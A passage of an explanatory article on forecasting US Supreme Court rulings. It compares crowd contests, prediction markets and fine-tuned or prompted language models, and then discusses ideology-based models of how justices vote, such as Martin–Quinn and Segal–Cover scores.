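The OT2024 winner, Kirill Muzyka, is the clearest example of the players' advantage over a model. A political science student from St. Petersburg with no legal training, he listened to every argument and relied mainly on what he heard, especially friendly questions, since justices rarely help the side they will vote against. When the argument left him unsure, he turned to the justices' earlier decisions. He found technical cases about the wording of statutes harder than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often arrive undecided in technical cases. His score of 4,840 out of 4,950 amounts to 484 correct votes out of 495, which is very high even for someone who could revise until the day of each ruling.

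As the term goes on, players gain information that has little to do with the merits of a case. Each justice usually writes about the same number of opinions from each sitting, the two weeks or so in which the Court hears a group of cases. Late in the term, players can therefore infer who is probably writing the remaining opinions. If a conservative justice is the only one without an opinion from a sitting, that justice is probably writing the remaining decision, which is a strong clue to who won.

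Tom Goldstein, a Supreme Court litigator, used this method in 2011 to forecast the last cases of the term on the news site SCOTUSblog. Blackman (2011), in *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, compared his forecasts with the crowd's on 14 cases and reported that the crowd won, with 11 right to Goldstein's nine. But Goldstein made no forecast in two of those cases. The crowd got between nine and eleven of the other twelve right, so it may only have tied.

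Blackman says the crowd made its forecasts for the contest months before the expert did, when no one could yet work out which justice was writing which opinion. If he is right, the crowd did at least as well as an expert who had more information, though 14 cases are too few to prove much.

Stiglitz describes the crowd's results and his model's as "not strictly comparable". His model predicts when the argument ends, using only the case documents and the transcript. Players can also read commentary, follow the political climate and forecast later. In the 2017 study, Katz and colleagues kept only each player's last forecast of each vote and dropped about 91,000 earlier ones. Most players rarely revised their forecasts, but some of the highest scorers revised often, and the most accurate rules gave those players the most weight. A fairer test would score every forecast as it stood on the day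 of argument.

The comparison is unfair to the crowd in one respect, because its members forecast rulings before they happened, while Katz and colleagues simulated the 2017 model's forecasts afterwards. They used a database that, according to Stiglitz, takes a team months to compile for each term. Running such a model live takes a lot of work, and The Volokh Conspiracy lists the burden of coding each case among the reasons why Blackman's team stopped.

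Access to commentary helps players, but it also gives them the same information and the same mistakes. Blackman and his co-authors compared forecasts with press and blog coverage for ten cases from October Term 2009 and found that the two were correlated. Players can also see the league's combined forecast while making their own, which makes their errors even less independent.

### Betting on rulings

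A prediction market is another way to combine forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents implies a 25% chance. More confident traders can stake more money, which gives their forecasts more weight without anyone having to choose a weighting rule.

In 2012 the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could require people to buy health insurance. On the prediction market Intrade, the odds that the Court would strike down this mandate rose from under 40% before oral argument to over 60% afterwards, according to KFF Health News' *These Health Law Bets Aren't A Figure Of Speech*. When the odds later stood at 58%, a similar share of FantasySCOTUS players, 54%, expected the Court to strike it down. Oral argument had changed the players' forecasts little. Intrade's odds were near 80% in June and about 70% just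 before the Court upheld the mandate, according to HuffPost (2012).

This one miss isn't enough to support HuffPost's conclusion that markets and crowds aren't very wise, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. But the case does illustrate a shared error. A post on the faculty blog of UC Davis School of Law traces many of the wrong forecasts to the tone of the oral argument, and points out that Chief Justice Roberts had said nothing there inconsistent with his vote to uphold. Of the four legal scholars whose forecasts The American Prospect (2012) checked, three were right, and two of those had made their forecasts about two years before the argument. The journalist Jeffrey Toobin had also expected the Court to uphold the law, but changed his mind after the argument. None of the forecasters foresaw that the Court would uphold the mandate as a tax.

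Oral argument moved the market in the right direction in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the October Term 2025 case about whether an emergency-powers law allowed the president to impose tariffs. Traders staked more than $10 million on the case on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets. The government's odds of winning fell from about 40% on the morning of the argument to about 25% afterwards, and the Court ruled against the tariffs 6–3, as Bomboy (2026) reports. The forecast's Brier score improved from 0.16 to 0.06. But a forecast of 45% would also have been on the right side, and it takes many rulings to distinguish skill from luck.

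Elections offer a larger test. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the markets beat every model based on polls in the national presidential race, and Kalshi also beat them in the state and Senate races. The exception was the markets on individual House districts, where traders had little to gain by correcting a bad price, so trading was thin and accuracy suffered. Most of the Court's cases would also attract little trading. A dispute over the wording of a pensions statute won't attract $10 million, so the tariff market is a poor guide to how well markets would forecast the rest of the docket.

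## How well do language models forecast Supreme Court rulings?

Crowds and markets need forecasters for every case, and few people forecast a dispute over a pensions statute. A language model can read the briefs in that dispute as easily as those in a tariff case. It can also take in the wording of the statute and the lawyers' arguments, which were not among the six inputs of the 2002 model.

Researchers have used language models to forecast rulings in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on past cases and the justices' votes in them, so that it learns how each justice tends to vote. The other is prompting, which means giving a general-purpose model the documents from a new case, with no extra training, and asking how the Court will rule. Fine-tuning requires a carefully prepared record of past cases, and the resulting model goes out of date as justices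 leave. Prompting takes minutes, but the model's information about the Court then comes from whatever its general training text contained.

*Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023), an early attempt at fine-tuning, trained nine models, each on the opinions one justice had written, and tested them together on 96 real cases. The system did better than random guessing, which is a low bar for the Supreme Court because always predicting reversal does too.

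### When the ruling is in the training text

A language model's training text ends at a date called its training cutoff. For every major ruling before that date, the text probably includes news reports and legal commentary, and often the opinion itself. Asking the model to "forecast" one of those rulings mostly tests its memory.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 110 Supreme Court cases, all decided by the end of June 2025 and all with a dissent. For each case, the models received a summary of the facts and the central yes-or-no question, with no information about any justice. On average, their answers matched the Court's in 91% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that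 the models "mostly recall" the rulings.

The models are much more likely to have remembered these rulings than to have reasoned their way to them. Nobody who forecasts pending cases across a whole term gets close to 97% right, and at least one justice dissented in each of these cases.

Memory can also distort tests that don't ask for the outcome. In another part of the study, the models had to predict how one justice answered the question, using only an unnamed profile of the justice's legal philosophy, such as whether the justice put the text of a law above its purpose. They were right 83% of the time when the justice had been in the majority, but only 41% of the time when the justice had dissented. The profile helped a lot, since without it they gave the dissenter's answer only 9% of the time, but even with it they usually gave the Court's answer when the justice had dissented.

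Testing a model only on rulings issued after its training cutoff mostly prevents it from having seen the outcomes, but researchers have to check the cutoff for each model. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) lists cutoffs for a dozen models. GPT-4o's training text ended in September 2023, just before October Term 2023 (OT2023) opened, so that whole term is a fair test for it. Training text for o3, a later OpenAI model, ran to the end of May 2024 and could include every OT2023 ruling released by then.

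A model that can search the news needs a second precaution, because an article published before a ruling may have been edited after it. Lu tested models on 334 general forecasting questions, giving them news articles retrieved after the events with a search tool that filtered by date. Lu then added 130 questions and collected the articles on the day each question opened, before anyone could know the answer. The models scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the date filter worked.

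### How the Experience Model works

Stiglitz calls his fine-tuned model the Experience Model, after Holmes's remark that the life of the law has been experience, not logic. It is built on Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion weights (adjustable numbers) that anyone can download and retrain. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024, before OT2024 opened, so its original training text can't contain that term's rulings.

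For each case, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and outside groups, and the transcript of the oral argument. He then used language models more powerful than the one making the forecasts to extract a structured summary. It covers the legal question, the consequences of adopting one rule over another, how often each justice questioned each side and in what tone, and basic facts such as the lower court and the area of law. He gave the forecasting model these summaries because the full documents contain a lot of irrelevant detail. With only about a thousand past cases to learn from, a model would pick up quirks of those cases that don't help predict new ones.

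The summaries could still have leaked information about the rulings. Llama 3.1 predates the OT2024 rulings, but the models that wrote the summaries may not. If one of them had a ruling in its training text, its summary of the legal stakes could have leaned toward the grounds the Court chose. Any leak was probably small, because the forecasting model's 82% accuracy is well below what Zheng and colleagues found when models could recall the answer.

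Stiglitz then trained the model on the votes from OT2010 to OT2023, one justice and one case at a time. Adjusting all 70 billion weights to fit a few thousand votes would risk overfitting, so he used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each block of them. The adapted model replaces a grid of weights W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers, while B and A together hold 256,000 if their narrow sides are 16 numbers across. Training took three to four hours on a single graphics processor.

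During training, the model loses −log(p) points, where p is the probability it gave to the vote the justice actually cast. It loses 0.11 points if it gave that vote 90%, 0.69 if it gave it 50% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Because confident mistakes lose so many points, the model learns to be confident only when past cases support it.

Small changes in data preparation mattered more than the training settings. Stiglitz found that some of the training data was malformed, and fixing it raised accuracy by two to four percentage points.

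Each forecast averages several runs of the model on the same case and justice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. This resembles a random forest in that it combines slightly different versions of one model so that their individual errors partly cancel.

### From nine votes to one ruling

Stiglitz uses the average probability for each of the nine justices to simulate their votes and forecast the case. The forecast depends on how correlated the justices' votes are, so he needs a way to give the simulated votes a realistic correlation.

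In each of the 10,000 simulated votes on a case, justice i gets a score

Zᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

and votes to reverse if the score falls below a threshold set so that this happens with the justice's forecast probability. M is a random number that all nine justices share, like an argument that goes badly for one side. Each εᵢ is a random number for that justice alone. If ρ is 0, the shared number drops out and the votes are independent. If ρ is 1, only the shared number is left, and justices with equal probabilities always vote together. Stiglitz set the strength of this link using earlier cases. The forecast probability of reversal is the share of the 10,000 simulations in which the Court reverses.

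### Five more cases than always-reverse

The Experience Model correctly predicted 74% of the 501 votes in OT2024, about 43 more votes than a baseline that always predicts reversal. It also correctly predicted 46 of the 56 cases (82%), against 41 (73%) for the baseline. With only 56 cases, the standard error of the model's 82% score is about five percentage points, so its long-run case accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. That range includes both the baseline's 73% and the crowd's 76%.

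Comparing the two forecasts case by case gives a somewhat more precise estimate of the model's lead. They differed in only nine cases, so the lead of five cases has a standard error of about three. This favors the model but is not conclusive. If the true lead is this large, a study would need about 150 cases, or nearly three terms, for an 80% chance of confirming it at the usual level of statistical significance.

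The model's probabilities are stronger evidence of its skill than its yes-or-no forecasts. Its Brier score on individual votes was 0.17 (lower is better), while a forecaster who always put the chance of a vote to reverse at 65% would have scored 0.23. When the votes were sorted into ten groups by forecast probability, each group's average forecast differed from the actual share of votes to reverse by about six percentage points on average, which is good for a model working from text.

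Stiglitz also reports that the model was right every time it was at least 75% confident. He describes its probabilities as close to a bell curve with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points, which would put about 14 cases above that mark. If 14 cases were picked at random from that term, the chance that all of them were reversals would be less than 1%. He may have chosen the 75% threshold after seeing the results, which would make the record less impressive, but luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

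### The lean toward "reverse"

The model mostly erred by predicting reversal when the Court affirmed. Of the six cases in which the Court unanimously affirmed, Stiglitz lists only one that the model got right. The five it missed include *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court upheld a law that threatened to ban the app. The model also missed both 5–4 affirmances. These counts conflict with his breakdown by vote margin, which implies only three errors in all 23 unanimous cases, so one of the two must be wrong. But the model clearly leaned toward reversal overall, forecasting 47 reversals when there were 41.

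Stiglitz thinks the model leans toward reversal because it predicts the usual outcome when a case gives it little information. Its probabilities support this explanation. They average about 65%, which implies about 36 reversals in 56 cases, fewer than the Court delivered. Converting the probabilities to yes-or-no forecasts creates the lean, because a case with a 55% chance of reversal then counts as "reverse" just like a case with a 95% chance. The probabilities are therefore a better guide than the labels for a litigant who wants to know how likely the Court is to affirm.

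The accuracy also varied by justice and by subject, and it fell when Stiglitz trained a version without the oral arguments.

### Prompted models do about as well

Stiglitz reports that Amit Haim and colleagues, in a 2026 working paper, prompted several general models to forecast OT2023 and got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly below the 83% that FantasySCOTUS players scored that term. The best of these models matched the Experience Model's score from the following term without fine-tuning, but the two terms may not have been equally hard, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning is pointless. Some of the models' accuracy could also come from recall, depending on their training cutoffs, because OT2023's last rulings came out in the summer of 2024 and many of the models that researchers would use today have later cutoffs. But the scores are far below the 91% that Zheng and colleagues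 found for recall, so the models were probably not just recalling the outcomes.

The wording of a prompt can change the results a lot. In Lu's test on general questions, o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 when asked directly for a probability. When asked to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event, it scored a worse 0.199, not far from the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. So a poor result may be due to the prompt rather than the limits of the model.

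In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four prompted models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on every argued case of October Term 2025. All four were released before the term opened, so none could have learned the rulings in training. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington argue that the usual scores overstated their skill. Much of their accuracy on individual votes reflected how the justices usually line up and had little to do with analyzing the case.

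A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster reads nothing about the cases and always predicts that the six justices appointed by Republican presidents will vote for the conservative side and the other three for the liberal side. Here is how the rule would do in an invented term of ten cases:

| Ruling | Cases | Votes right | Winners right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 along ideological lines | 4 | 36 of 36 | 4 |
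| 9–0 for the conservative side | 3 | 18 of 27 | 3 |
| 9–0 for the liberal side | 3 | 9 of 27 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 63 of 90 | 7 |

The rule gets 70% of votes and 70% of winners right without using the briefs, but it gets the margin right in only four cases. A model's vote accuracy has to beat a rule like this one before we can conclude that the model learned something from the documents. Beating a forecast of reversal in every case isn't enough, because a forecaster who knows only the justices' reputations can often do that.

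### Why the models predict too many divided rulings

Stillwell and Harrington also found that the four models predicted ideologically divided rulings far too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

The clearest numbers come from Isgur, in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, a summary of ideas from her book *Last Branch Standing*. Isgur, who edits SCOTUSblog, gave a popular AI model the briefs from each OT2024 case:

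| Vote | Share the model forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6–3 | 42% | 15% |

Even if the model correctly forecast every actual 6–3 ruling, it also wrongly forecast 6–3 in at least 27% of the term's cases.

The model predicted unanimous rulings less often than they occurred, even though unanimity was the most common result in OT2024. A forecaster who has to name a single margin for each case and isn't sure should name the most common one, and would therefore predict unanimity more often than it happens. Answering "9–0" every time, with no knowledge of the cases, would have got 42% of the margins right.

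The language models that Stiglitz and Haim tested picked the winner of Supreme Court cases about four times in five. Isgur concludes that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting the outcomes of these cases, but her numbers don't show that because they measure only vote margins. A model that forecasts a 6–3 reversal in a case that ends 9–0 to reverse has still picked the right winner.

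She blames the models' training text, citing a study that found that the use of words such as "liberal", "conservative", "Democrat" and "Republican" in media coverage of the Court tripled between 1980 and 2023. A model that learned about the Court from that coverage will tend to treat each case as a fight between two camps. Accurate, unslanted coverage can have the same effect. Newspapers write much more about a 6–3 abortion ruling than about a unanimous one on bankruptcy procedure, so divided rulings would still make up a far larger share of the training text than of the docket.

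The briefs probably add to the problem. Lawyers on each side write as though the stakes are high, and the Court may then decide the case without resolving their dispute. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case from OT2024 that could have looked partisan, the Court held unanimously that federal courts had no power to review the government's decision. The case is one of the unanimous affirmances that the Experience Model missed.

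Fine-tuned and prompted models may be making the same kind of mistake. When the documents give little guidance, both default to what their training data suggests is usual. The Experience Model, trained on a thousand rulings, defaults to "reverse", while a prompted model, which learned from what people write about the Court, defaults to a partisan split. Telling a prompted model how often the Court has been unanimous might help and would take almost no effort, but it would correct only the total number of unanimous forecasts. The model would still have to predict which cases will be unanimous.

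### Forecasts made before the ruling

The best protection against leakage is to publish a forecast before the Court rules. The Economist did this with its SCOTUSbot system, first on headline cases from OT2024 and then on several from OT2025. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete against the language models in forecasting OT2025 cases, with a closing date of July 1, 2026.

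In The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, SCOTUSbot forecast that the Trump administration would lose the birthright citizenship case 8–1. The administration lost, and justices from both ideological camps supported the judgment. The forecast is a counterexample to the pattern in Isgur's test, since SCOTUSbot didn't expect the usual partisan split in one of the most political cases of the term. But observers also expected the administration to lose, as Feldman notes, so picking the winner was easy. A handful of famous cases like this one can't show whether SCOTUSbot or the public forecasts better.

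*Chatrie v. United States* was a harder test. Police had used a geofence warrant, which demands the location records of phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants. Contributors to the National Law Review, also writing after the argument, gave the same case materials to three commercial legal AI products (Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis Protégé). All three forecast that the Court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining his records had been a search, so all three had the direction right but the margin wrong.

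The three AI products did better than an experienced reporter who heard the argument, but always predicting reversal would have given the same answer as the products. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may rely on similar underlying models and make the same mistakes.

Stiglitz has been running a version of the Experience Model on the October 2025 term and posting its forecasts online as the term proceeds. They cover ordinary cases as well as famous ones, so they are a better check on the 82% than forecasts of famous cases alone.

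### Newer models and a shortage of rulings

The models in these tests are now old. Llama 3.1 is more than two years old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times. Models' general forecasting ability has improved quickly since. In 2025, Lu found that the best models were still clearly worse than expert forecasters on general questions, and estimated from the trend that models would catch up before May 2027.

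Language models have roughly caught up with professional forecasters. The professionals were still slightly ahead in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results* from Metaculus, a forecasting site that compares them with AI systems. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a statistical tie on questions from May to August, with ten professionals ahead of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, compared with a gap of 20 points in spring 2025.

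The spring results also suggest how much the choice of model matters. Metaculus ran many systems with the same prompt but different language models. The best of them used GPT-5.1, which is newer than any of the four models Stillwell and Harrington tested. That system finished 18th in the overall tournament, behind systems that did more than send one prompt to one model.

A current model, set up well, would probably forecast the Court better than the 2025 models did, but how much better is harder to say. Systems in a general tournament can search the news for evidence, while most Supreme Court cases get little coverage. The cases the justices agree to hear also tend to be hard.

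Results from Zheng and colleagues show that already decided cases can't settle how well language models forecast. A model whose training text runs to the summer of 2026 can be fairly tested only on OT2026, which opened in October and will produce most of its rulings in 2027. At 55 to 60 rulings a term, collecting the 150 or so cases needed to confirm a lead like the Experience Model's would take until about 2029, by which time the language model would be long out of date. Stiglitz suggests extending this kind of forecasting to the federal courts of appeals, which decide many more cases, so a test there could show much sooner whether a model's lead is real.

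## Where does ideology predict the justices' votes, and where does it fail?

Political scientists take seriously the idea that ideology shapes justices' votes, though the language models that forecast too many party-line splits exaggerated it. The attitudinal model holds that justices vote mainly according to their policy preferences. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth set it out most fully in their 1993 book *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model*. They argue that Supreme Court justices can vote as they like because they hold office for life, choose their own cases and answer to no higher court.

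Police searches show how the theory works. Searches run from mild, such as a glance into a car stopped for speeding, to severe, such as a warrantless search of a bedroom. Each justice's attitude sets a point on that scale beyond which a search becomes unacceptable. The facts determine where a case falls on the scale, and the justice votes according to whether it lies beyond that point. The theory also predicts unanimous rulings, for example when a search lies beyond every justice's point.

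The legal account holds that justices mostly decide cases the way they claim to in their opinions, by applying the text of the law and earlier decisions as they understand them. Lee Epstein and Jack Knight set out the strategic account in *The Choices Justices Make* (1998). They agree with Segal and Spaeth that justices want particular policies, but add that no justice can get them alone. A justice needs four colleagues for a majority, and Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes the Court's reading. A justice may therefore sign a narrower opinion than she would like to keep a fifth vote.

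Most votes could be explained by the justice's preferences, by the law or by bargaining with colleagues. When a conservative justice votes for a prosecutor, the cause could be a dislike of crime, the wording of the statute or a deal with a colleague. These explanations predict different votes only when preference and law favor different outcomes, and forecasters tend to get those cases wrong.

### Placing nine justices on a line

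Any test of the attitudinal model needs a measure of ideology. The most common one is the Martin–Quinn score, which Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, both members of the 2002 forecasting project, published that same year. It gives each justice a position on a single line for each term, with liberals at the negative end and conservatives at the positive end. The only inputs are votes. For justice j in case k in term t, the model calculates

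z = αₖ + βₖ · θⱼₜ + ε

and the justice votes to reverse if z is above zero.

- **θⱼₜ** is the justice's position on the line in that term.
- **βₖ** is how much position matters in this case, and in which direction. If it is positive, conservative justices are likelier to reverse. If it is negative, liberal justices are.
- **αₖ** pushes all nine justices toward reversing (if positive) or affirming (if negative), whatever their positions.
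- **ε** is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It stands for everything else that affected this justice's vote in this case.

The probability of a vote to reverse is Φ(αₖ + βₖ · θⱼₜ), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

Suppose one justice is at −3, another near the center at 0.5 and a third at 2.5, and a lower court has issued a liberal ruling on gun control. If α is 0 and β is 1, their chances of voting to reverse are 0.1%, 69% and 99%. The votes of the two justices at the ends are nearly certain from their positions, but the vote of the justice near the center is in doubt.

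Now suppose the case is about a filing deadline, with an α of 1 and a β of 0. The justices' positions drop out of the equation, so knowing them doesn't help forecast the votes. Every justice has the same 84% chance of voting to reverse. There is a 79% chance that at least one of the nine dissents, but a dissenter is as likely to come from the left as from the right.

A computer estimates the justices' positions and the numbers describing each case together, by searching for values that make the votes likely. Martin and Quinn assumed that each justice's position moves by a small random step from one term to the next, so one odd term shifts a score only a little. They left out unanimous rulings, which fit any ordering of the justices. The scores reflect only the divided cases, which were 58% of the docket in October Term 2024.

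The equation describes past votes better than it forecasts new ones. Before a ruling, a forecaster knows roughly where each justice stands ideologically, but α and β are specific to each case, and the model can estimate them only from that case's votes. The forecaster therefore has to guess from the documents whether ideology will matter and which side it will favor.

### Is the line really ideology?

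If a justice's ideology score is high because he votes for conservative outcomes, the score can't also explain those votes. This is a serious problem for anyone who offers the scores as evidence that ideology causes votes. A forecaster can still use scores from earlier terms to predict later votes, but using a term's own scores would be leakage.

Quinn himself raised a different doubt in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (2010), written with Daniel Ho. They point out that the line may just as well reflect differences in legal philosophy. The model uses the justices' votes, but not their opinions or any information about politics. If the justices who stick most closely to the words of a statute tend to vote together, and so do those who care most about its purpose, the model will put the two groups at opposite ends. People add the labels "left" and "right". The estimates would fit equally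 well with the ends swapped, so Martin and Quinn had to specify in advance that justices such as William Douglas belonged at one end and those such as William Rehnquist at the other.

One reply to the circularity objection is to measure ideology before a justice has cast any votes. Segal and Albert Cover did this in 1989 with newspaper editorials published before the Senate confirmed each nominee. They counted an editorial as 1 if it called the nominee liberal, 0.5 if moderate and 0 if conservative, then averaged these values to get the nominee's score. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the justices' later votes in civil liberties cases, so they accounted for 64% of the variation among justices.

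It doesn't settle Ho and Quinn's point, though, because editorial writers judge nominees partly by their legal philosophy, so "conservative" in an editorial may already mean "reads statutes literally".

Segal–Cover scores are also too coarse to forecast today's Court. They separate liberals from conservatives well. Sotomayor scores 0.78 and Kagan 0.73, while the six Republican appointees range from 0.07 to 0.23. But the scores rank those six poorly. Kavanaugh has the most conservative score (0.07) and Thomas one of the least conservative (0.16), yet Kavanaugh votes near the center of the Court and Thomas at its right edge. Some justices also change after they are scored. Harry Blackmun scored 0.115 in 1970 and retired as one of the Court's most liberal members.

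### Party-line cases are the easy ones

Stiglitz broke down the accuracy of the Experience Model in OT2024 by the final vote, and set it beside the accuracy of the FantasySCOTUS crowd:

| Final vote | Cases | Model, cases right | Crowd, cases right | Model, votes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 87% | 87% | 75% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 89% | 89% | 86% |
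| 5–4 | 8 | 75% | 75% | 68% |

Leaving aside the 9–0 cases, for which Stiglitz's counts conflict, the 6–3 cases were the easiest to predict and the 7–2 cases the hardest. Stiglitz attributes the 6–3 result to ideology, since many of those rulings split the six Republican appointees from the three Democratic ones, and a justice's record predicts such votes best. He suggests that lopsided votes often come from technical questions on which the justices have no strong prior views, or from procedural grounds that nobody had focused on.

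The model got eight of nine 6–3 cases right and six of ten 7–2 cases. These samples are small. If its five errors had fallen at random among the 19 cases, at least four would have landed on 7–2 cases about one time in five. The gap in votes is harder to attribute to chance, with 86% of 81 votes predicted correctly in the 6–3 cases and 66% of 89 in the 7–2 cases, though errors on votes in the same case tend to occur together. The crowd had the same trouble with 7–2 cases, which suggests that the cases were hard and not just that the model was weak.

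Not all nine 6–3 cases were party-line votes. SCOTUSblog counted ideological 6–3 splits in 9% of OT2024 cases, or five or six of them (cited in Schramm, 2026, *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?*). A litigant also can't use the 89% directly, because nobody knows that a case will be 6–3 until the Court decides it.

The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, against an average of 67% for March, April and May. The Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until June, and Stiglitz concludes that these are controversial but not hard to predict, because the justices divide along familiar lines. He doesn't say how many June cases there were, but June normally brings far more rulings than the five or six decided by party-line votes, so those votes can't account for most of the model's success that month.

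### Which justices are predictable?

Stiglitz found that the liberals Sotomayor and Jackson were the easiest justices to predict, but Alito and Thomas, who have the most conservative Martin–Quinn scores, were among the hardest. If ideology drives votes, the justices furthest from the center on both sides should be the easiest to forecast, because their preferences nearly always point the same way.

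Raw accuracy is a misleading guide here, because some justices vote to reverse much more often than others. The precision and recall figures in his breakdown make it possible to work out how often each justice did so, and hence what a forecaster would have scored by always predicting a vote to reverse:

| Justice | Votes | Model | Always "reverse" | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 56 | 86% | about 69% | 17 |
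| Jackson | 56 | 86% | about 72% | 14 |
| Roberts | 56 | 77% | about 74% | 3 |
| Kavanaugh | 57 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Kagan | 56 | 71% | 64% | 7 |
| Barrett | 56 | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Gorsuch | 53 | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Thomas | 56 | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| Alito | 55 | 67% | 56% | 11 |

The model predicted Kavanaugh's votes more accurately than Alito's, but only because Kavanaugh votes to reverse so often; nothing else in the model helped predict his votes. Relative to the baseline, the model did best on Sotomayor, Gorsuch and Jackson, followed by Alito and Thomas, and worst on the three justices in the center. This ranking fits the attitudinal model much better than the raw accuracy percentages do.

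Few of these differences are statistically reliable. Stiglitz reports tests only for comparisons with Sotomayor. The model's accuracy for her differs significantly from its accuracy for Alito (p = 0.02), Barrett and Thomas (both 0.04) and Gorsuch (0.05), but not from its accuracy for Kagan (0.07). The gap between Alito and Kavanaugh could easily be due to chance, as could the model's six-vote leads for Alito and Thomas over a rule that always predicts reversal.

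Alito and Thomas might be harder to forecast than their scores suggest because of the cases the Court takes. It takes four votes to accept a case, so the six conservatives can fill the docket without help, while the three liberals need at least one conservative vote. Stiglitz argues that many of the hard cases the conservatives choose therefore divide them. The Court also took 13 cases that term from the Fifth Circuit, the most conservative of the appeals courts, and reversed ten of them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025). In cases like those, the most conservative vote is often a dissenting vote to affirm. In decisions with full opinions that term, Alito dissented 14 times and Thomas 13 times, more than Sotomayor's 12.

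### Criminal procedure

The Experience Model did worst on criminal procedure, even though Spaeth's coding scheme treats criminal cases as a simple matter of left and right. It predicted six of ten of these cases correctly, and the precision and recall figures imply that always predicting reversal would have done as well. Its accuracy on all other cases was 87%. It predicted 11 of 12 cases about judicial power correctly, while the 2002 model did worst on that subject.

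Stiglitz doesn't test whether the criminal procedure result is statistically significant. If the model's ten errors had been spread at random among the 56 cases, there would have been about a one in fifteen chance of at least four falling in criminal procedure. That figure overstates the evidence, because he could have singled out whichever subject the model predicted worst.

He suggests that criminal procedure may leave more to the justices' discretion than other areas of law. He also suggests that the criminal cases that reach the Court may raise more unusual legal questions, because a defendant facing prison will pursue a long shot that a company would settle. The model's probabilities reflected this difficulty. It gave criminal cases an average 54% chance of reversal, the lowest of any subject with more than five cases, against 69% for cases about economic activity. With forecasts that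 close to even, 60% accuracy is about what one should expect.

### Four ways to misread a case

In *Thompson v. United States*, a borrower had told debt collectors that he borrowed $110,000, which was true of his first loan but left out later ones. The government prosecuted him under a statute that punishes "false" statements made to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The model forecast that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they rarely side with criminal defendants. Both voted with the rest of the Court to reverse, on the ground that a misleading statement is not necessarily false.

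In the Martin–Quinn equation, the forecast assumed a large β when the true one was close to zero. Stiglitz thinks the two justices' commitment to textualism, the view that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a law's words, may have outweighed their doubts about defendants. Cases like this favor the legal account. A defender of the attitudinal model could answer that neither justice had strong policy views about statements to debt collectors, so textualism had little to outweigh.

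The model's forecast for *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* was wrong for a different reason. Texas required websites with sexually explicit material to check their visitors' ages, and the Fifth Circuit had let the requirement stand. The model forecast that Alito and Thomas would vote to reverse, in favor of the websites. Conservative justices have often used the First Amendment to strike down regulation in recent years, and the model may have given that pattern too much weight. The Court upheld the law 6–3 in an opinion by Thomas that Alito joined.

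The vote followed party lines exactly, so ideology explains it very well in hindsight. But the model got the sign of β wrong, which put the conservatives on the wrong side. Conservatives dislike regulation of speech and also want to keep pornography from children, and a justice's score doesn't show which concern will matter more.

The nuclear waste case *NRC v. Texas* brought two conservative commitments into conflict, limiting who can take an agency to court and limiting what agencies can do. Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the challenger had no right to judicial review. Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch would have gone on to rule against the agency. A forecaster who expected the six Republican appointees to side with Texas and the three Democratic appointees to side with the agency would have got six of the nine votes right and the winner wrong. The split was among the Republican appointees,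 but it still fits the Martin–Quinn scores in hindsight, since the three dissenters sit at the conservative end of that scale.

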